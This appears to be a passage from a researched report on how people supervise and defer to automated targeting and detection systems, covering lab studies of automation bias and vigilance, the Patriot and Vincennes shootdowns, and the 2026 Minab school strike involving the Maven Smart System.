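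The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI probably helped, but acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, and a statistical adjustment based on five practice rounds may not fully remove that advantage. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, but the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

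### Machine advice and human advice

People who are reluctant to follow a machine's advice may be just as reluctant to follow a human's, so a study has to give some people the same advice from a human to find out. In the nine-country survey, people switched most often for a human analyst when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when they described the adviser as still in testing. West Point cadets treated humans and AI almost alike but switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. Favoring the well-tested adviser is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the accuracy of the advice did not depend on the description.

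Israeli military personnel approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI system, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). Shereshevsky ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, and it appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its two experiments had 2,015 participants and used a realistic copy of an AI system that helps select targets. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

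Shereshevsky uses the result to challenge a common assumption among legal scholars that officers will defer to AI until their approval is a formality. For example, Dorsey and Bo (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias and speed can distort human oversight. Shereshevsky found no sign of automation bias, but cautions that this was a single study with clear limitations.

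The finding is important because of who took part, but it shows only which source people preferred. Suppose that officers should approve 60 percent of a set of proposed strikes, but they approve 90 percent when a colleague recommends them and 80 percent when a machine does. They prefer the colleague's advice, but they still approve too many of the strikes the machine recommends. Whether their preference is a mistake also depends on which source is more accurate. If the machine is worse than intelligence officers at recognising civilians, people ought to be more cautious about its advice, especially when many civilians could die.

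The effect of explanations is similarly ambiguous. The abstract says explanations made participants evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, which would be a clear improvement. But closing the gap between acceptance of machine and human advice also means approving relatively more of the strikes the machine recommends, which is an improvement only if those strikes are justified. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

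These results seem to conflict with reports from Gaza. Fortune (2024), citing Israeli intelligence sources, reported that an AI program called Lavender named people as suspected militants and that its choices received little human review. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide. In their view, what mattered was how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept. Georgia Tech (2026) likewise argues that lax rules of engagement probably mattered more than automation bias. An officer who distrusts a machine may still approve its targets quickly if the rules allow its error rate, and an experiment on individual judgement would not show the effect of such rules.

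### Why the results differ

The five studies asked people to do different things and then measured different aspects of what they did.

| Study | Participants | What they could judge from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students, 423 people online | Memory of a photograph seen for 0.65 seconds | Switched in 58% and 67% of disagreements |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | Partly hidden aircraft | Switched in 23% of all rounds with advice |
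| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 young civilians | Partly hidden aircraft | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence from a machine or from officers | Approved strikes less readily on the machine's word |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 cadets | Video of the person they might shoot | Labels made no detectable difference |

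The best single explanation for whether people accepted a machine's advice is whether they had evidence of their own. In the drone task, the mark had vanished by the time the robot gave a different answer, so participants had only a faint memory to check it against. The Australian cadets were looking at the person they had to judge. However, people with poor evidence do not always defer. Airport screeners dismissed many true alarms for bombs they could not make out, but they had seen many false alarms, while the drone participants had never seen the robot make a mistake.

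Visible evidence does not explain the Israeli result, since an officer reading an intelligence summary usually cannot go and look at the target. Participants chose between two sources that were equally hard to check, and they may have preferred the one they could imagine questioning. That would fit with the gap closing once they had more detail, but the study would need to measure participants' expectations to confirm it.

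Time pressure explains less of the switching than it seems to. People switched less in the aircraft task, which had the tightest time limits, than in the drone task, where they could take as long as they liked to answer. The drone participants did not get a proper look at the evidence, and more time to think would not have changed that. Within the aircraft survey, people did switch slightly more in the harder rounds, which had both shorter time limits and hidden features.

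Expertise at a task probably gives people less reason to take advice, as the practice scores in the aircraft survey suggest. Knowing the machine probably also helps people judge when to take its advice, but none of the five studies gave participants much chance to learn about the machine. Participants in the drone task got no feedback, and practice on the aircraft task taught people about their own accuracy, not the adviser's. In the building-search game, by contrast, players saw after each site whether the advice had been sound.

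The advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was also much worse than an army would knowingly accept. Random advice gives researchers many errors to study, but it may lead them to underestimate the danger of accurate machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a machine be right 200 times in a row has good reason to trust it and little practice at catching its mistakes.

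Real consequences could make people more or less willing to accept a machine's advice. An officer afraid of killing a civilian might check more carefully, as the caution about collateral damage in the Israeli study suggests, but the same officer might accept any warning out of fear for the patrol. Participants in the drone task said they took it seriously, but the West Point cadets worked for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course, and nobody in any of the experiments could get hurt.

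The safest prediction from these experiments is that people tend to defer to an unfamiliar machine when their own evidence is poor and they have had no reason yet to doubt the machine, and give its advice less weight when they can see for themselves. They can still misjudge what they see, as the clips with the camera show. The experiments do not support a general claim that people trust machines too much, or too little, when they choose targets.

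### Blame and practice

Dobos and colleagues describe two further ways machine advice might affect soldiers' judgement. One is moral buffering, an idea they take from the engineer Mary Cummings. A person who acts on a machine's recommendation may feel less responsible for the result, and so take less care to get it right. The other is moral deskilling, a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Ethical judgement may be a skill that needs practice, and soldiers who regularly leave it to a machine may lose the ability to make such judgements themselves.

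Moral buffering could affect a soldier's first decision with a new system, and should be strongest when the soldier expects to feel guilty. Moral deskilling would take months or years to develop, and would show up when the machine was unavailable or gave no guidance.

Participants in the Israeli study were least willing to follow a machine when many civilians could die. If people used machines to escape guilt, as moral buffering suggests, they should have been most willing in those cases. The finding does not rule out moral buffering, however, because a human intelligence officer can share the blame too, perhaps better than a machine can, since a commission of inquiry can question an officer. Participants who preferred human advice for the most harmful strikes may have been looking for that protection. Researchers could test this better by asking people how responsible they felt and varying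 whether they expected to explain their decision afterwards.

Moral deskilling remains untested, because all five studies measured short-term behaviour. To test it, researchers would have to follow officers who regularly use targeting software and compare how they and similar officers who don't use it judge difficult cases unaided. They would also need to test both groups at the start, since officers who are already less interested in moral questions might be the ones who choose to work with the software. Even without such a study, the hypothesis is plausible enough that an army should not ignore it.

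### Hundreds of decisions a day

Participants in the drone, aircraft and gun-camera experiments made 10 or 12 decisions each. Actual targeting can involve far more decisions and last much longer. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* cites a report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people shared that work, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target. Participants in the aircraft survey had even less time for each decision, 7 or 10 seconds, but they judged only ten aircraft.

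The experiments do not test errors of omission either. They measure how people respond to a recommendation or label, not whether people would notice a school the software had failed to mark. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect such errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider. The experiments also test people one at a time, although a target may pass through several analysts, a lawyer and a commander, each of whom may assume someone else has checked it.

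Even if people's judgement stayed as good as it was in the laboratory, mistakes would add up over many decisions. Suppose an officer reviews 50 recommendations a day from a system that is right 90 percent of the time, so that five are wrong. The West Point cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 percent of such cases. At that rate, the officer would do so about once every two or three days. Nobody has measured what the rate would be after a month of reviewing mostly correct recommendations.

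## Watching an automated system and taking over from it

An officer who reviews 50 mostly correct recommendations a day, a screener behind a baggage detector and a soldier watching a self-driving vehicle are all supervising machines. Their job is to notice and correct the occasional failure, and people do this badly for several separate reasons.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, describes his Clock Test, which imitated a radar display. People watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the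 occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

Later researchers found this "vigilance decrement" in many other tasks. At least half of the decline usually comes in the first 15 minutes. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

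Psychologists still disagree about why detection declines. People may lose sensitivity to the signal, or they may set a stricter threshold for reporting one. Two teams reached opposite conclusions in 1963. The two explanations are hard to separate because people in these experiments give few false alarms. A stricter threshold should reduce both hits and false alarms, but if there are hardly any false alarms, only the hits can fall. The calculation can then show a loss of sensitivity that has not occurred. People may also stop looking for a while. When one team reanalysed data from a large online and laboratory study, such lapses explained the results better than lost sensitivity did.

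A supervisor who gives people breaks should help those whose attention has lapsed, but a break may do little for someone who has learned to expect no signals. Expectation does seem to matter. A 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggested that people begin a watch expecting too many signals and gradually report fewer as they learn the true rate. An officer who has just trained with many simulated bombs could adjust in the same way at a real checkpoint.

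### Missing what rarely appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

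*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a much stricter threshold for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professional screeners and radiologists did not clearly differ from novices. The average effect may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. The paper also had usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

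Some of these misses come from haste. When most images are harmless, people get into a rhythm of answering "nothing there". *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) suggested that people could correct many of these mistakes if allowed to change their answers. That is unlikely to be enough at an airport, though. In 2009, Michael Van Wert and colleagues gave people the same chance in simulated baggage searches, and the participants still missed many rare targets.

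People are also more likely to miss a particular object if it is rare. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had seen the rarest items less often, so they may also have been worse at recognising them.

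In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 percent of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known targets, and pointing out the T after each answer, helped students find more of the other Ts. But when students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. If the same is true of bombs, threat image projection will help airport officers find the designs in its image library but help much less with new ones.

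Feedback helped the people in Mackworth's experiments, but it can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "nothing there" in studies where people were told after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that an image was harmless, so people learn to expect harmless images. Feedback that exaggerates how many targets people miss has had the opposite effect.

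### Checking a machine that performs steadily

Operators have another reason not to look at something when they know software is already checking it. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested this with 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. There were 16 faults every ten minutes. The software missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves.

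For some participants, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5 percent) in every ten-minute period. For others, it always caught nine (56.25 percent). For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. People whose software varied soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People whose software was steady caught far fewer, and they did no better with the poor software than with the good. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used steady software improved but never caught up with the others.

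Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The difference between steady and varying software appeared after about 20 minutes. There was no difference when watching the gauges was the only task, and people then caught the faults very efficiently. They seem to have neglected the gauges because the other tasks needed their attention. Moving the gauges to the centre of the screen in a later version of the experiment did not solve the problem.

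In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because software would handle the gauges, but they also said that the software was not completely reliable. Participants were therefore partly following instructions when they paid less attention to the gauges. This may even have been a sensible use of time with the better software, but it is harder to justify with software that misses seven faults in ten minutes.

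Giving operators fewer tasks would help, but probably not everywhere. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review that found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as looking for cancer in medical scans. An army also wouldn't want to make a machine less consistent to keep its operators alert. The performance of field equipment varies anyway with weather, terrain and enemy tactics, but it may be steady for weeks before a soldier sees the first change.

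### Taking back control

Someone who notices a failure still has to work out what is going on. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this with a navigation task in which an expert system helped people at five levels, from no automation to full automation, and then failed. After the failure, people who had been using full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had been working by hand, and they understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the main reason was that these people had only been watching, receiving the information without having to use it. The effects were smaller at levels of automation that left people with part of the decision.

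In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved performance in routine conditions but worsened it when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The loss of performance after a failure was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information and chose actions.

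The trade-off can sometimes favor automation. Suppose a team working by hand identifies 85 percent of targets correctly. With a machine, it identifies 95 percent when the machine works and 50 percent when it fails. The team does better with the machine as long as it fails less than about 22 percent of the time. But this average can mislead a commander if the failures all come at once, such as when an enemy starts jamming the sensors.

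In 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned whether the effect occurs in complex workplaces. They studied licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power station simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Control-room operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues beside them, all of which could help when automation fails. Military crews have some of these advantages but often far less time, so neither set of results transfers directly to them.

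How long a person goes without control probably matters too. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults work by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten minutes, then by hand again. The participants were not significantly worse at the task when they took it back. But ten minutes is too short to forget how to use a joystick, and a pilot who spends years watching an autopilot may well lose some skill.

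Kahn and colleagues illustrate this danger with Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the crew's actions then stalled the aircraft. Automated protection had made stalls so uncommon that pilots had little practice handling them. The cockpit also produced a burst of warnings that made it very hard to understand what was happening. The crew might have recovered with more practice or clearer displays.

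### How many robots one person can supervise

Armies want each operator to supervise several robots, partly because operators are scarce. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich devised a simple estimate of the limit, called fan-out:

number of robots = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably by itself, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 robots. While the first robot works alone, the operator has just enough time for the other three.

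The estimate assumes that the robots take turns. If both times vary at random around the same averages (following exponential distributions), several robots will often need help at once. With four robots, each would wait about 21 seconds on average for the operator, even though the operator would be idle about a fifth of the time. The formula also leaves out the time the operator needs to remember what a robot was doing. If that adds ten seconds to each interaction, the limit drops to three robots.

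It also treats all waiting as equally harmless. A 21-second pause in an empty field only loses time, but a robot that has stopped halfway through lifting a bomb may not be safe for that long. The operator must also know which robot needs attention, which is hard when a robot has misclassified an enemy as a friend and carried on as normal.

People may struggle with fewer robots than the formula allows. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite studies in which operators did better with two vehicles than one but found three or more hard to manage. They then had 41 people each supervise four simulated drones, which flew themselves and photographed possible targets. The mission was to label the targets as friendly, neutral or enemy and choose a safe route for a convoy. The researchers varied how the labelling worked:

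| Level | Who labels a target |
|---|---|
| Manual | The person, without help |
| Advice | The person, after seeing the software's suggestion |
| Consent | The software, but the person must confirm or change the label |
| Veto | The software, and the person may change the label afterwards |

The drones detected about 92 percent of the targets and labelled about 92 percent of those correctly. People identified more targets correctly at the consent and veto levels than at the other two, and had less stress and a lower workload. However, the more the software did, the more of its wrong labels people left uncorrected. At the veto level, people also found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed.

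The overall score improved anyway because the software mislabelled only two targets per mission. The score counted every target equally, whereas a commander would care much more about a friendly soldier labelled as an enemy. People chose a wrong route in four of 41 missions at the manual level, where they did all the labelling themselves, none at the advice level, one at the consent level and two at the veto level. Those numbers are too small to rank the levels, but they don't support the idea that more manual work leads to a safer final decision.

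### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air-defence crews supervise automation under much greater pressure. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar range of modes in the two systems. Either the crew or the software can identify each tracked object. The software can then choose targets for a person to fire at, or fire by itself unless someone stops it.

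The two services used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default and noted that a crew has little time to respond to a ballistic missile. The Navy gave several qualified sailors the job of identifying a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The soldiers sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power. The soldiers had about a minute to decide, and they fired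 in self-defence.

The board found several causes besides the decision to fire. The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, covering types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The soldiers had trained to recognise general threats, but not to spot false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

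Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. By then, crews were keeping their launchers on standby to prevent another accident, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired without a further command. In Scharre's account, nobody specifically decided to fire at the F/A-18, whereas a person had approved the attack on the Tornado.

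Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns as examples of automation bias. Army doctrine favoured the automatic mode, training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues also quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with an inadequately trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system".

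That explains why soldiers were ready to believe the Patriot, but it is less clear what a more sceptical crew could have done. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person shows automation bias only if there is evidence against the machine that they fail to consult or disregard. They think the Patriot cases qualify because operators had noticed that some displays were wrong. This was a good reason to doubt the system in general, but the soldiers could not tell from it whether the track in front of them was a missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had one independent check, the electronic query, and it seemed to confirm the software's mistake.

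The strongest reason for doubt was the base rate. The US Defense Science Board, which reviewed the Patriot's performance, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. With dozens of Patriot batteries monitoring so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate was likely to produce some false missile tracks. Soldiers could hardly work that out in a minute, but their commanders could have done so before the war, when they chose the classification rules and the default mode.

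### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655. All 290 people on board died. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with what the crew said they had seen. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending the type of identification code that civilian aircraft use. But several crew members believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. One sailor had reported a military code associated with F-14s. He may have picked it up from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was probably still pointed at the airport.

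Aegis had recorded evidence that pointed to an airliner, but identifying the aircraft was the crew's job, and they had labelled it as unknown and presumed hostile. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly, but they go too far in also saying that it identified the aircraft as civilian.

The usual lesson is that the crew paid too little attention to an accurate machine. They were under great stress. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Fogarty's investigators thought that once someone had reported an F-14, others unconsciously interpreted what they saw to fit that report.

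This explanation fits the mistake about altitude, since the correct figures were available on the ship. But the displays made the mistake easy to make, because they showed altitude only as a number on small screens. To tell whether it was rising or falling, a sailor had to remember one reading and compare it with the next.

Later analysts suggested another source of error. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number after combining data from two ships, and the old number then went to an American aircraft descending far away. A sailor who entered the old number would have received an accurate altitude for the wrong aircraft. If that happened, at least one crew member was watching the system and believed what it displayed. The same is true of the sailor who reported the military code.

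Neither the Patriot crews nor the Vincennes crew had a quick way to check a particular track against separate evidence. People often present the two cases as opposites, with the Patriot crews trusting their system too much and the Vincennes crew trusting theirs too little, but advice to change their level of trust would not have helped much at the time. Less trust in the Patriot would have left its soldiers with a minute to decide and nothing else to go on, and more trust in Aegis could have strengthened the Vincennes crew's belief in the military code.

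A sceptical crew may fire just as readily if its rules require it. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, which warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might not be working. It advised them to have other aircraft look at an unidentified contact, but if there was no time for that and no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

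## Machine-assisted targeting in war: the Minab school strike and other cases

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during morning lessons and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had about ten years to discover that the building on its target list had become a school, whereas the Patriot and Vincennes crews had minutes at most to discover their mistakes. Later reports describe an old database entry that a long series of checks failed to correct, though many critics had blamed AI for the deaths because planners had used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that includes AI.

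### What Maven does between a sensor and a strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The Maven Smart System is the project's main software platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most of the steps in the table. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets.

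| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Puts satellite images, drone video, radar and reports on one map | Direct sensors and add reports |
| Detecting objects | Draws a yellow box around objects it recognises | Review and confirm the labels |
| Choosing targets | Can suggest targets and help rank them | Decide whether a target is lawful and worth attacking |
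| Choosing a weapon | Compares aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | Pick one |
| Ordering the strike | Passes on the order | Approve the strike |
| Checking the result | Shows new footage of the site | Judge what the strike hit |

A person is therefore in the loop for each strike, but approving a strike is not the same as rechecking the facts behind it.

Maven saves a lot of time. Its founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that people once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers with Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS calls the 1,000 or more targets on the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the platform supported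 almost all of 13,500 US strikes there. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but these figures measure only speed and volume.

Maven also includes a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, which analysts can use to ask questions about the data in ordinary language and summarise documents. Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in public over limits on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some early accounts of the Iran campaign described Claude as the system that picked the targets. Defense One (2026) considers that misleading because Claude is only one part of Maven. The image recognition that draws the yellow boxes is separate software.

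The accuracy figures that people who doubt Maven often cite are too old to describe the system that planners used in 2026. Bloomberg published these Pentagon figures in 2024, and image recognition has changed too much since then. The figures, which Air Force Times repeats, are about 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. They also measure how well software recognises an object in a picture, which mattered little at Minab. According to Albergotti, the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The site in Minab was a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance, and its label came from a database.

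### The strike and the death toll

Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were at the school. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and phoned their parents to come and get them. The second missile hit that room. Just Security counts three missiles in all, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted two. After investigating for months, the Associated Press still listed the number as unknown in 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

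Reported death tolls also vary. Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' early figure, and Amnesty later published its own. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and the CNN reporter Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, give other figures.

| Source | People killed | Children among them |
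|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, own figure | 156 | more than 120 |
| UN mission, according to EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| Just Security | at least 165 | not stated |
| Iranian authorities, according to Amnesty International | 168 | at least 110 |
| Klare | more than 170 | most were students |
| Defense One | 175 | not stated |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The Iranian figures are inconsistent. The number 168 is the total death toll in one count and the number of children killed in another, so someone may have confused the two. The judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but broke them down into 66 boys and 54 girls, which adds up to 120. The UN's and Amnesty's totals differ by only one and are probably the best available, although in July there was still no complete list of the dead.

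AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission also rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the military base next door had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. Amnesty concluded that guided weapons struck the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the base. The missiles therefore seem to have hit the building that planners had aimed at. Anzalone's statement that the US "intentionally targeted a school building" could mean that planners chose the building or that they knew it was a school, but reports on the database support only the first reading.

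### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Just Security adds that the watchtowers were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt and the walls were blue and pink. The school had been visible on the internet for years.

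None of this reached the target database of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, which kept listing the building as military. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years late.

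In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff also reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The New York Times reported that the military used images about seven years old. If so, they were taken around 2019 and should have shown the fence, so their age alone does not explain the mistake. Avoiding it also required someone to examine the images closely enough to see that the building had changed.

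Shortly before the war, analysts were updating database entries but could not finish in time. The databases contained warnings that information about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in their hurry to provide targets for the start of the war.

Several more checks could still have caught the error:

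- Target vetting is an optional process that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.
- Reviewers normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did so for Minab.
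- Military lawyers review targets too, but Just Security points out that a legal review based on the old classification would not have exposed the error.
- Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role, according to EconoTimes.

Maven then recommended the site as one of the first day's targets, according to Bloomberg's sources. Its recommendation added no independent evidence that the building was military, because the site still had its old label in military records. The database, the legal approval and Maven's recommendation relied on much the same information, so a reviewer who treated them as three separate confirmations would have overestimated the evidence.

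### Three accounts of the cause

News organisations have given three different accounts of what went wrong, all relying largely on anonymous sources.

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, blamed human error. They believed analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an image comparison or even an internet search could have revealed the school. A similar mistake happened without AI in 1999, when the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

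Albergotti's sources are probably right that suitable software could have found the school, but software can only catch such an error if someone has set it up to look for one. The military was already using Maven, which did not stop the strike.

CNN's sources put more of the blame on senior commanders, who knew that some of their information was old and went ahead. Bloomberg's sources, who were involved in the Pentagon's internal review, described several causes in September. One was the outdated record, and another was that some staff at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said that Maven had cut the time needed to compile proposed targets from hours to minutes.

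These accounts are compatible and differ mostly in which failure they emphasise. If the database had been correct, the planners would presumably have removed the school from the list. If commanders had acted on the warnings, an analyst might have looked at a recent image. Without Maven, the database would have been just as wrong, but planners would probably have prepared fewer targets for the first day.

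Suppose that one in 500 listed targets has become a civilian building without anyone updating its entry. A campaign that strikes 100 targets has about an 18 percent chance of hitting at least one such building, and a campaign that strikes 1,000 has about an 86 percent chance. Software can therefore make a disaster more likely by letting people act on more of their old information, even if its recommendations are no worse than a human planner's.

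The evidence for automation bias is weaker. To establish it, investigators would need to know what staff believed Maven had checked. Staff might have assumed, for example, that a recommended target had passed a new analysis when the software had only carried over the target's old label. Just Security raises a similar concern. But commanders who saw a warning and bypassed it to save time knowingly took a risk, and they could have done the same with a paper list.

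None of the accounts claims that software ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That leaves open what that person knew about the building and how carefully they considered it.

### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

Within days, a preliminary US military inquiry found that the US was at fault for the strike and that outdated targeting data might be the reason, the New York Times reported on 11 March. In a Washington Post article carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed that American forces appeared to be responsible. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *Iran*, argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

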